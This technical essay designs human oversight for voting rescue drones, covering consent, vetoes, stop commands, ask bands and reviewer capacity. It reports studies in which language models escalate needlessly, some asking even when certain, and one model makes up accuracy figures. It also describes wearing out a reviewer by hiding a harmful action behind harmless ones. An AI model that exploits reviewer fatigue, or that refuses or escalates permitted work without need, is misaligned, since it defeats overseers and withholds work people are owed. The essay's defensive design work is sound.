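- how close typical tallies come to the threshold, and how the group's error rates change if every agent's chance of voting yes shifts by five or ten points
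- what happens when the evidence slowly strengthens and then weakens, if agents respond to one another's votes
- forecasts that the engineers wrote down before the tests, alongside those of a much simpler model
- differences between simulations and field trials, and the conditions that nobody tested

The number of trials limits how low a false-trigger rate the engineers can promise. Five field trials without a false trigger are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 45%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the engineers need about 300 trials without a false trigger, all in the conditions the promise covers. If an update changes how the drones vote, the engineers have to start counting again.

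## Where a person can stop or change the decision

So far the coordinator has had no part in the count. A coordinator who wants a say during the flight could vote alongside the drones, approve each drop before it can happen, veto a drop during a waiting period, or steer the drones while they search.

To compare these positions, suppose the coordinator sees the drones' images, approves a drop at 95% of occupied spots and 10% of empty ones, and makes mistakes independently of the drones. As before, four out of five spots are empty, and leaving a person behind is as bad as wasting four rafts.

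### One voter among many

If the coordinator becomes an eighth equal voter and the threshold stays at four, the coordinator's vote decides the outcome only when exactly three drones vote yes. This happens at 2.9% of occupied spots and 17.3% of empty ones, so the coordinator would have to judge every spot to decide the outcome at about 14% of them.

The coordinator's vote can also add a drop but not prevent one. If four drones say yes, the raft falls however the coordinator votes. If exactly three say yes, it falls only if the coordinator also says yes. The chance that someone is at a spot with three yes votes is only 4%, so the coordinator's yes should trigger a drop only if it is at least six times as likely over a person as over empty water. This coordinator's yes is 9.5 times as likely. A coordinator no better than a drone would make the group's decisions worse, because that yes would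 be only 3.2 times as likely.

Raising the threshold to five solves this problem, because the coordinator's vote then decides whether the drop happens when exactly four drones vote yes. Counting the coordinator's vote twice is the most accurate way to combine the votes for this coordinator and independent drones. A drop then needs yes votes from three drones if the coordinator agrees and five if the coordinator votes no.

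| Coordinator's position | Harm per 100 spots, in wasted rafts | Harm if the coordinator fails to answer one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None, threshold 4 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Equal vote, threshold 4 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Equal vote, threshold 5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Double vote, threshold 5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Required consent, plus four drones | 7.1 | 14.4 |
| Veto over a drop by four drones | 7.1 | 7.2 |

The ranking changes if the drones tend to make the same errors. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the harm is about 29 without a coordinator, 21 with the double vote, and 17 with required consent or a veto. When five drones misread the same chimney, a coordinator can't stop the drop with a double vote, but can stop it by withholding consent or using a veto.

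### A required consent

A designer can choose weights that make the coordinator's consent necessary. For example, if the coordinator has a weight of 4, each of the seven drones has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 8, the drones can reach only 7 by themselves. The coordinator can't act alone either, and needs the votes of four drones.

The group needs the person's consent exactly when

total weight of the machines < threshold

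If the machines' total is at least the threshold, they can act without the person by all voting "yes". Otherwise, even a unanimous "yes" is not enough. The person's weight doesn't affect this condition, but it determines how many machines must agree, which here is 8 − 4 = 4. Where "no" votes subtract from the tally, the number to compare with the threshold is the highest tally the machines can reach.

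Weighting the coordinator's vote by accuracy doesn't make the coordinator's consent necessary. Under the log-likelihood weights, this coordinator's no vote subtracts 2.9 from the tally, but the seven drones' yes votes add 8.1, so the drones would drop the raft despite the objection. If the drones' errors are independent, that decision would usually be right. A designer who still requires consent gives the coordinator more authority than the accuracy figures justify, perhaps because nobody trusts those figures.

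The arrangement can also fail without anyone noticing. If an eighth drone joins the group, the drones' combined voting weight rises to 8, and they no longer need the coordinator if they all vote yes. The same happens if an update doubles the weight of one accurate drone, or if a software fault counts one drone's vote twice. Making the coordinator's consent a separate condition is safer because no change to the weights can remove it. The carrier would then release the raft only if both at least four drones have voted yes and the coordinator has approved.

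The coordinator would receive about 25 requests per hundred spots, 19 of them for real people. An unanswered request counts as a refusal, so the harm in the table doubles when the coordinator misses one request in ten. With independent drones, requiring the coordinator's consent does more harm than having no coordinator if more than about one request in 60 goes unanswered.

### A veto during a waiting period

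Under a veto, the group announces the drop, waits, and goes ahead unless the coordinator objects. This differs from required consent only when the coordinator doesn't answer in time, in which case the group makes the drop under a veto but not under required consent.

The better default depends on how strong the group's evidence is when it requests a decision. In every hundred spots, 25 get yes votes from at least four drones, and of those, about 19 hold a person and about six are empty. If no one answers the request, the drones should therefore fly on only if wasting the raft is more than 3.4 times as bad as leaving someone behind. For most irreversible actions that harm people when they go wrong, acting wrongly would be well over 3.4 times as bad as wrongly holding back, so requiring consent would be safer.

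Silence can also mean that the request never arrived. The coordinator's silence tells the carrier something only if the coordinator has seen the images. The ground station can send a short signal every second so that the carrier can detect a broken link. The designer then has to choose a separate default for that case.

### The time budget

A veto works only if there is enough time to use it:

time from alert to irreversible action > delay of the alert + noticing + understanding + deciding + delay of the command

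With a single count, the tally reaches the threshold without warning, so the time a person needs to intervene has to come entirely from the waiting period before the group acts. Every rescued person then waits that much longer for the raft.

A tally that builds up over time can give an earlier warning. Suppose the leaky accumulator, with a gain of 1, a leak of 0.05 and a trigger at 10, alerts the coordinator at 6. If a person is there, the average tally takes about ten steps to climb from 6 to 10. If every look detects the person, it takes only six or seven steps, and a cautious designer would plan for that case.

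Ten steps at three seconds each take 30 seconds. In the experiment reported in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), messages took ten seconds to travel each way. That delay would use up 20 of the 30 seconds. On a fast climb, the person would have almost no time to think, or the command would arrive too late. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) also chose to wait 10 to 20 seconds before helping a stuck robot, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

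An earlier alert gives the coordinator more time to step in but causes more false alarms. Over empty water the tally fluctuates around 5, so an alert set to go on above 6 would be on nearly a quarter of the time. A coordinator watching a hundred empty spots would have more than 20 alerts open at any moment. Raising the alert level to 8 cuts that to about 2% of the time, but the alert then comes, on average, less than six steps before the trigger. The designer can keep the later alert and add a waiting period after the trigger, which gives the coordinator a known amount of extra time.

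### Steering the members

The coordinator can also influence the decision without voting, by telling the drones where to go. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, give three reasons a swarm may need an operator: to compensate for weaknesses in the robots' programming, to supply information the robots can't sense, and to tell them when the mission's goals change. In the flood, for example, the coordinator might learn by telephone that a family is on the roof of a school.

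Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, simulated 100 robots that chose a site the way honeybees do. They ran the simulation 30 times in each of ten environments, with no people involved. In eight environments, on average, between 58% and nearly all of the robots committed to the best site. In the other two, only 9% and 3% did, because an adequate site was close to the robots' base and the best one was farther away, near traps and obstacles. A person looking at a map could have helped the robots choose the best site in those two environments.

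But a person who controls the whole swarm can ruin it with one mistake. Crandall and colleagues therefore proposed *shared control*, in which the robots treat human input as one influence among several. The operator can place a virtual marker that attracts or repels robots. Robots sometimes ignore the marker, it expires after a while, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck in one place.

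Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, tested similar markers on 36 people, who each guided 100 simulated bee-like robots through three missions of up to 16 minutes. One group could place eight markers at a time, another could place one, and a third could place one while software limited how many robots responded to it. The maps were accurate in one mission, left out the best site in another, and gave wrong site qualities in the third. Without a person, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of runs.

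| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight markers | 50% | 67% | 92% | 69% |
| One marker | 92% | 33% | 58% | 61% |
| One marker, limited by software | 75% | 33% | 42% | 50% |

People with eight markers did worst when their map was accurate. In four of those twelve runs, the swarm failed to settle on any site in time. Ashcraft and colleagues saw that operators could prevent agreement by continually placing markers, over many sites or just one. With a faulty map, eight markers let people explore and check what the map showed. Each percentage in the first three columns comes from only twelve runs, and the overall differences between the levels of influence were not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the right amount of influence depends on how good the operator's information is.

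The limiting software had worked well with simulated operators but failed with real ones. It left people with too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. Ashcraft and colleagues also thought that participants spent most of their time trying to influence the swarm, and that letting them make the final choice would have saved much of that time.

### One operator and four collectives

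In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020), each of 28 operators supervised four collectives of 200 simulated drones at once. Each collective had to find the best target within 500 metres and move there. A drone treated 15 messages in a row supporting the same target as a quorum.

The operator had three commands. "Investigate" added ten uncommitted drones to a target's supporters, and "abandon" made the collective drop a target. "Decide" committed two drones, or 1% of the collective, and those two then converted the rest. The operator could use "decide" only after at least 30% of the collective favoured the target, so the operator could speed up a decision but not impose one that had no support.

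The study compared a bee-like rule, a version that corrected the rule's bias towards nearby targets, and a version in which the drones didn't deliberate and left the choice to the operator. In the table, an intervention is a case where an operator made a collective abandon a target that at least 10% of its members supported.

| How the drones choose | Correct without operator | Correct with operator | Minutes per decision, without → with operator | Interventions per 12 decisions |
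|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee-like rule | 52% | 79% | 2.5 → 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Corrected rule | 75% | 88% | 4.8 → 4.0 | 2.2 |
| No deliberation | – | 93% | – → 5.3 | 5.0 |

Operators helped most where the drones were weakest. When the best target was the farthest away, drones using the bee-like rule found it 7% of the time alone and 56% of the time with an operator. With the corrected rule, an operator raised the success rate from 64% to 81% and intervened less than half as often. Operators who made every choice themselves were the most accurate, but their lead over the corrected rule was not statistically significant. They also took over a minute longer per decision and sent twice as many commands.

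These results probably overstate the operators' ability. The screen showed each discovered target's estimated quality as a shade of green, so a person could compare all the targets at a glance, whereas each drone knew only what it had seen or heard. A coordinator who has to judge a blurred thermal image has a much harder task. Operators also always used the version without deliberation last, when they had the most practice.

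When a coordinator steers a group that votes, the coordinator's opinion can influence the votes. If the coordinator tells the drones that someone is on the roof, and they take this into account when they vote, the result can be seven yes votes that only repeat the coordinator's guess. The panels of language models that followed a false message about their peers failed in much the same way. The coordinator should therefore direct where the drones look but keep any opinion out of their votes. For example, if the coordinator sends three drones to look at the roof from the other side, their votes add new evidence.

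### Commands that come too early

A correct command can do harm if it arrives while a swarm is still responding to the last one. Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field with 40 hidden targets. Each robot misread a new heading slightly, then corrected it by averaging with its neighbours. Another command brought the errors back. The researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while *neglect benevolence*.

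| Condition | Targets found | Heading commands |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| Ten seconds' delay each way | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Same delay, with a display predicting the robots' positions | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The delay reduced the number of targets found, but the predictive display recovered most of the loss. The delay also made people send fewer commands, which kept the swarm better connected. So some of the commands people sent without the delay were counterproductive, even though they found more targets overall.

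*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reported an experiment in which people learned to intervene close to that moment, and did better with displays that showed the swarm's progress towards agreement.

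Waiting for the swarm to settle can help when a coordinator wants to steer the drones, because redirecting them halfway through a round of looks may lose the looks they were about to complete. The coordinator gains nothing by waiting to stop a release when the raft is about to fall on an empty roof.

### Whether people check what they approve

The calculations for consent and veto assume that the coordinator catches 90% of wrong drops, but people who approve a machine's recommendations often catch a far smaller share of its errors.

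The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval request per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

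Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But its figures on ordinary use show a similar pattern. Users approved 97% of individual requests, though most were probably harmless. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so people do object to some kinds of request.

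Drones with a latent correlation of 0.6 would waste rafts on 21% of empty spots. Requiring the coordinator's consent would lower this to 18% if the coordinator caught only 13.6% of wrong drops, and to 2% if the coordinator were attentive.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

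Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the United States Military Academy. The study measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed problems the system failed to mention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A coordinator who can approve with one tap but has to fill in a form to refuse will approve more wrong drops.

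Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", and that people who see the machine's answer first are more likely to agree with it. They also argue that people gradually lose the skills they would need to notice an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that oversight often lapses without the user noticing. Its findings come from interviews with or observations of 12 people about their everyday use of AI, followed by a controlled study with 36.

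Adding machines makes this worse, because the number of requests grows with the number of agents while the person's attention stays limited. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. A group of drones that visits two spots a minute would send the coordinator a request every two minutes on average. Ten such groups would send one every 12 seconds.

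The coordinator is there to provide an independent judgement, which is especially important when the drones share errors. An interface that first shows "six of seven drones say yes" could sway that judgement. It would be better to show the images first, record the coordinator's judgement, and only then reveal the tally. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on human-swarm teams in disasters, likewise holds that meaningful control depends on conditions such as what operators can see and how the system displays uncertainty, not just on having a human in the loop.

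### Why stopping should need no vote

Nuclear engineers have long combined machine votes with a human override. In many reactors, four separate instrument channels monitor quantities such as pressure and temperature. If two of the four show a dangerous value, the protection system shuts the reactor down. Suppose each channel independently misses a real emergency 1% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. The two-out-of-four rule then misses about four emergencies in a million and shuts down needlessly about six times in 10,000. A three-out-of-four rule would swap these figures, which would be worse because a missed emergency does much more harm than a needless shutdown.

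An operator in the control room can also shut the reactor down by hand, even if two channels have not voted for a shutdown. A fault in the voting logic should not block the command.

The reactor's channels vote to stop, whereas the drones vote to act, but in both systems the person can stop the action alone. Starting a raft drop should need several votes as well as any consent, because the raft is gone if the coordinator starts one wrongly. Stopping a drop should need only one command from one person, since the drones can hover, look again and drop the raft a minute later if the stop was a mistake.

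That command should act on the release mechanism, not on the votes. If a coordinator tries to stop a drop by changing some drones' votes, the other drones may switch them back, as in the swarm with two stable states. The command also has to reach only one drone, the carrier. If the radio loses one message in five, a single stop command fails 20% of the time, but three copies all fail less than 1% of the time, provided the losses are independent. The carrier should confirm that it has stopped, so the coordinator knows whether to try again.

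Making a drop easy to stop also makes it easier to block a good one, by mistake or on purpose. If three people can each veto a drop and each independently refuses 5% of good ones, together they block about 14%. An attacker who can forge stop commands can keep the raft from reaching anyone. The carrier should therefore accept stop commands only from people it can identify, and log each command.

### When stopping is dangerous

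Stopping is safe only if the state that follows is safe. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, so it needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

A drone has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A "stop" command that cuts the motors drops the drone on anyone below, while one that makes it hover works only until the battery runs low. If the carrier has already begun to lower the raft on a line, stopping halfway may leave the raft out of reach and the drone tethered to it. The designer has to decide what "stop" means at each stage, including the point after which finishing is safer than stopping.

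Stopping only some of the drones in a group can be worse than stopping all or none of them. If each of seven drones has an independent 95% chance of receiving a general stop command, all seven receive it only about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, some drones halt while others fly on, perhaps into the hovering ones. The command may also halt a drone that was relaying the coordinator's messages to the carrier.

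If the coordinator stops a drop and nobody lifts the stop, the person in the water is no better off than if the drones had failed to trigger it. The coordinator therefore needs separate commands for "hold this drop", "cancel this drop" and "end the search". A hold should expire after a set time, and the carrier should warn the coordinator before it does. The drones can keep searching and voting during the hold so that the coordinator has an updated tally to review.

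## Setting thresholds so that people stay involved

A coordinator who has to approve every drop spends most of the time confirming decisions the drones got right. The drones could instead ask only about doubtful spots, which takes two thresholds. They drop the raft if the tally reaches the upper threshold, fly on if it is below the lower one, and ask the coordinator if it falls in between. This middle range is the *ask band*.

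### Where the band begins and ends

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when an automated agent should ask a person. Asking always costs some of the person's time. Acting alone costs nothing if the agent is right, so its expected cost is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. The agent should therefore act alone only if

confidence > 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

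If an error is 20 times as bad as asking a person, the agent needs to be more than 95% confident to act without asking. If an error is 100 times as bad, it needs to be more than 99% confident.

The drones can make two kinds of error, so the rule gives two bounds on the probability that someone is there:

- drop the raft if it is above 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a wasted raft)
- fly on if it is below cost of asking ÷ cost of leaving a person behind
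- ask the coordinator otherwise

If asking is so expensive that the bounds cross, the band disappears and a single threshold is best.

Suppose that nine out of ten spots are empty and, for now, that both errors are equally bad. Before the vote, the odds that someone is there are 1 to 9. Six yes votes out of seven are 286 times as likely over a person as over empty water, so they raise the odds to about 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

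| Yes votes | Chance that a person is there | Share of all spots | If an error costs 20 times as much as asking | If it costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | below 0.2% | 68.1% | fly on | fly on |
| 3 | 1.8% | 15.9% | fly on | ask |
| 4 | 18% | 6.3% | ask | ask |
| 5 | 73% | 3.8% | ask | ask |
| 6 | 97% | 3.8% | drop | ask |
| 7 | 99.7% | 2.1% | drop | drop |

At 20 times the cost of asking, about 10% of spots reach the coordinator. At 100 times, the band widens to between three and six votes, and the share rises to about 30%.

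The next table shows the results of these requests over 1,000 spots, 100 of them occupied, if the coordinator is always right. Without a coordinator, the best single threshold is five votes.

| Rule | Requests | People missed | Rafts wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at five votes, never ask | 0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| Ask at four or five votes | 101 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Ask at three to six votes | 298 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

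Answering the first hundred requests prevents about 22 errors, and answering the next two hundred prevents only four more. At six votes, the coordinator has to answer 33 requests to prevent one wasted raft, and at three votes, 55 to find one person.

One of the two errors is usually worse than the other. If wasting a raft is 20 times as bad as asking and leaving a person behind is 80 times as bad, the upper bound stays at 95% but the lower one falls to 1.25%. The drones then also have to ask when there are three votes, which raises the share of spots referred to the coordinator from 10% to 26%.

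### If the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the drones' errors are independent, that their probabilities are accurate and that the coordinator is reliable.

Shared errors do the most damage. With the latent correlation of 0.6 used earlier, seven yes votes mean a 59% chance that someone is there, compared with 99.7% if errors are independent. No number of yes votes then justifies dropping the raft without asking a person. At the 20-times cost, the band for asking should run from three to seven votes, which covers about 35% of spots. If the designer keeps the band at four to five votes, the drones waste about 70 rafts per 1,000 spots without asking anyone, instead of one.

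Inaccurate probabilities shift the effective threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts it by the same amount, so an agent that overstates its confidence by five percentage points and waits for 95% acts at 90%. For the drones, the bias could come from the prior. If only one spot in 50 is occupied but the drones still assume one in ten, they drop the raft at six votes, when they calculate a 97% probability that the spot is occupied but the true probability is 85%.

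A fallible coordinator makes asking less useful. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives the rule for a helper who is sometimes wrong:

act alone if confidence > helper's chance of being right − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If the coordinator is right 95% of the time and an error is 100 times as bad as asking, the drones need 94% confidence to decide without asking, instead of 99%. The ask band, which was three to six votes, shrinks back to four or five. At six votes, even a "no" from this coordinator would leave a 63% chance that someone is there, so the answer shouldn't change the decision. A designer who widens the band because errors are very harmful may therefore gain nothing unless the coordinator is also very accurate.

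### Language models' own thresholds

A designer could leave out the calculation and tell each agent to ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight language models would ask. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a comment toxic, and then chose whether to go ahead with the prediction or pass the decision to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in cases of that kind. The researchers varied this figure to estimate the stated accuracy at which each model asked half of the time.

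This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models had thresholds over 100%, so they would usually ask even if they were certain to be right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. Two models from the Qwen3.5 family differed by 25 points, and the two GPT-5 models differed by 38. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close to the truth only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

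The researchers then tried to get the models to use a threshold of 75%, which is correct if the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for asking. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice between acting and asking in 62% of cases. Stating the penalties raised this to 64%, and letting the model reason at length made no difference, but the two together raised it to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the same combination raised the share of right choices from 65% to 87%.

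Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost and comparing it with the cost of asking. The trained model then chose correctly in almost every case, including on a dataset it had not trained on. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At the four-times cost, where the decision depends most on the exact figure, it scored between 48% and 68%. The training taught the model to apply the rule to an accuracy it was given, but it did not teach the model to estimate its own accuracy.

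A few lines of ordinary code can do the same arithmetic. When a group of agents votes, it is safer for code outside the agents to decide whether to ask a person, based on the tally and measured error rates.

Shaikh studies the missing part, which is how an agent estimates its own chance of success. While a small model works on a problem, a separate statistical model uses the small model's token probabilities to update an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. If the estimate falls too low, a larger model takes over. The decision to hand over to a larger model has the same form as the decision to ask a person for help.

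On 257 programming tasks, the small model alone solved 62% and the large one 81%. With a fixed threshold, the pair solved 75%. The small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and the pair generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model alone. But each token from the large model takes more compute to produce, so the true saving is smaller than the token count suggests. The large model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, which limited how much asking it for help could improve the results.

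Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and asking have the same expected loss, using estimated probabilities adds at most the loss from an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. A better decision rule can't make up for a bad estimate. When up to 30% of the failing cases in a simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the share of cases passed on fell from 47% to 37% because the misleading cases looked safe. A coordinator who gets fewer requests than usual therefore can't conclude that the drones are doing better.

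The simulation also shows that an agent that can easily look again should wait for more evidence before asking, unless its prospects are very poor. In Shaikh's example, the best threshold for asking stayed below 10% until the last step, then jumped to 75%. Drones that can circle a roof again should likewise use a narrow ask band at first and the full band only when time runs out.

### Disagreement as a reason to ask

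A split vote is an easy way to tell that a case is doubtful. In Kota's study of prediction markets, the majority of three independent votes was right on 88.3% of the questions where all three models agreed, but only slightly better than chance, at 57.8%, on those where they split two to one.

If the system asked a person about every split vote, it would refer 18% of the questions to a person. But only about 89 of the majority's 203 errors came from split votes. The other 114 came from unanimous votes, so more than half of the errors would go unreviewed. If the system also asked about unanimous votes in which the models' average stated confidence was below the median, only about 12 errors would go unreviewed, but it would refer 53% of the questions.

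Agreement is a much weaker signal if the agents have talked first. In a second version of the experiment, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. They were right on only 57% of the 58 questions where they disagreed at first and then reached agreement. The drones should therefore base the ask band on votes they cast before hearing from one another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, found the same weakness in debates. Three models discussed 4,158 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. They disagreed at first on 1,963 of them, and 24% of these ended in a unanimous wrong answer. To catch such cases, the researchers averaged the models' probabilities for each option and kept every option above a cutoff. They set the cutoff with *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers, so that the right answer would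 be kept about 95% of the time. The system acted if only one option remained and otherwise asked a person.

At the end of the debates, this rule flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the unanimous right ones. It could flag unanimous answers because models that agree on an answer may still give it different probabilities. A simpler rule, which flagged cases where the leading option's average probability was below 95%, did almost as well, flagging 79% of the unanimous wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. Drones that send detector scores could likewise flag cases where they agree with low confidence.

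The workload depended heavily on the subject. With the 95% target, a system that acted as soon as one option remained would pass 2% of the maths questions and 94% of the law questions to a person. An average over easy and hard cases is therefore a poor guide for the coordinator to the workload on a day when every case is hard.

### Counting votes or letting a model decide

Some systems give the agents' recommendations to another model, which decides whether to act or ask. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested this arrangement on 2,400 requests based on accident reports and similar records. For example, a pilot might receive an order to fly passengers at night without the required training. Depending on the request, the right response was to comply, refuse or pass the decision to a higher authority. Three specialist agents looked for rule violations, hidden harm and a need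 for oversight. If they disagreed, they could revise their views before a final agent decided.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Three specialists and a final model | 55.5% | 28.3% |
| Majority vote of the three specialists | 59.7% | 14.7% |

The figures are averages over eight models. Needless escalations are the share of cases that a model passed on but should have settled itself. The vote left about 6% of cases unresolved, mainly because the specialists made three different recommendations. The last row excludes these cases. The vote also used the specialists' first opinions, while the final model could read their revised ones, so the way of combining opinions may not explain the whole difference.

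The final models also gave the specialists very unequal influence. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 70% of the time and a lone recommendation to comply 0.2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B did the opposite, following a lone recommendation to comply 81% of the time and never following one to escalate. Under identical instructions, a single request for human review is therefore usually enough to cause escalation in one system and has no effect in the other. When votes are counted instead, anyone can see how much weight each specialist has.

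The specialists' roles matter as well, because a majority vote among agents that all look for problems will still escalate too often. All three specialists looked for reasons not to comply, and one specialist's only job was to decide whether someone else should review the case. Removing that specialist from the Phi-4 system cut needless escalations from 42% to 23%.

### How many requests one person can answer

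The cost of asking rises with the number of requests, but the designer can estimate the load in advance:

share of the coordinator's time = groups × spots per hour × share of spots in the ask band × hours per request

A group that visits two spots a minute and asks the coordinator to judge 10% of them sends 12 requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, the coordinator is busy 10% of the time. Eight such groups take up 80% of the coordinator's time. With the wider band, three groups take up about 90%, and adding a fourth would produce more requests than the coordinator can answer.

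Delays become serious before that point. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to judge than others, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average time to an answer of 30 seconds ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy). That is 33 seconds with one group, two and a half minutes with eight, and five minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, which may be too long for someone in the water. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats the size of the review queue as part of the threshold setting, though its author has not measured how much attention this saves.

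If there are too many requests, the designer should drop the ones that prevent the fewest errors. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a request is most useful at five votes, where the drones would otherwise be wrong 27% of the time. Four votes come next at 18%, followed by six at 3% and three at just under 2%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. A program scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and became less reliable with each review after that. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. Because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, it shows what would follow from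 fatigue but can't measure how fast people tire.

An attacker can exploit the same limit. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones. The harmful action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the program forwarded 88% of routine actions, and never when it forwarded 26%. In a flood, someone could wear out the coordinator by putting heated dummies on roofs. A cap on requests protects the coordinator's attention, but the designer must then decide what the drones do with requests over the cap.

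### Checking the decisions nobody asked about

A coordinator who sees only the ask band learns nothing about errors outside it. Random audits can fill part of this gap. The drones send the coordinator a random sample of the spots where they would otherwise act alone, and these requests look the same as ordinary ones.

Audits work well for drops. In 1,000 spots, the drones drop the raft on their own about 59 times. If their errors are independent, 2% of these drops are wrong, but if the errors have a latent correlation of 0.6, about half are. Five audits would reveal at least one wrong drop 97% of the time with this correlation, compared with 10% if the errors are independent. Auditing one drop in ten would produce five audits in fewer than 1,000 spots.

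Random audits are a poor way to find missed people. The drones fly on from about 840 of the 1,000 spots and leave a person behind at three of them, so finding one such error with 95% probability would take about 750 audits. The designer can instead audit mainly the spots with three yes votes, or place dummies at some spots so that the right answer there is known. Images with known answers can also test the coordinator. If the coordinator approves most of the planted mistakes, their other approvals are weak evidence that the drones were right.

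An audit after the drop can measure the error rate but can't recover the raft. For irreversible actions, a designer may prefer to require consent every time. The drones would then have no upper threshold and would ask whenever they had four or more votes. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates two kinds of rules for software agents in companies. Hard rules always block an action or send it to a person, as with payments above a set amount, while soft rules only add a warning that the system weighs with other information.

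For the raft, universal consent adds fairly little work for the coordinator. It raises the share of spots that reach the coordinator from 10% to 16%, compared with 30% for the wider band, because the drones rarely vote to drop the raft. If the drones' errors are independent, the extra 59 requests per 1,000 spots prevent only one wasted raft. If the errors are shared, universal consent could prevent about 70, provided the coordinator catches them. It therefore mainly protects against the drones being less independent than the designer believes. It doesn't help people who got three votes or fewer, and nearly all the extra requests should be approved, which makes careless approval more likely.

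Requiring a person's consent every time is better than auditing when the actions are few and irreversible, but when they are frequent or reversible, an ask band with audits makes better use of the same amount of human attention.

### When the drones lose contact

If the radio link fails, the drones need a default for tallies of four and five. For a life raft, a threshold of five does less harm than a stricter one, though people often suggest a stricter threshold until contact returns. If the drones dropped a raft only at six votes or more, they would waste 1.2 rafts and miss 42 of 100 people over 1,000 spots. With a threshold of five, they would waste 11.6 rafts and miss 15 people.

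It suits actions that hurt people when they go wrong. It is also more secure, because jamming the group's radio can't make the group act more readily, although it can still stop the group from acting. A third option is to postpone the decision. The drones can mark the spot, leave one drone to keep watching, and send the images when the link returns. This avoids both errors if the person can wait.

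### When a threshold goes stale

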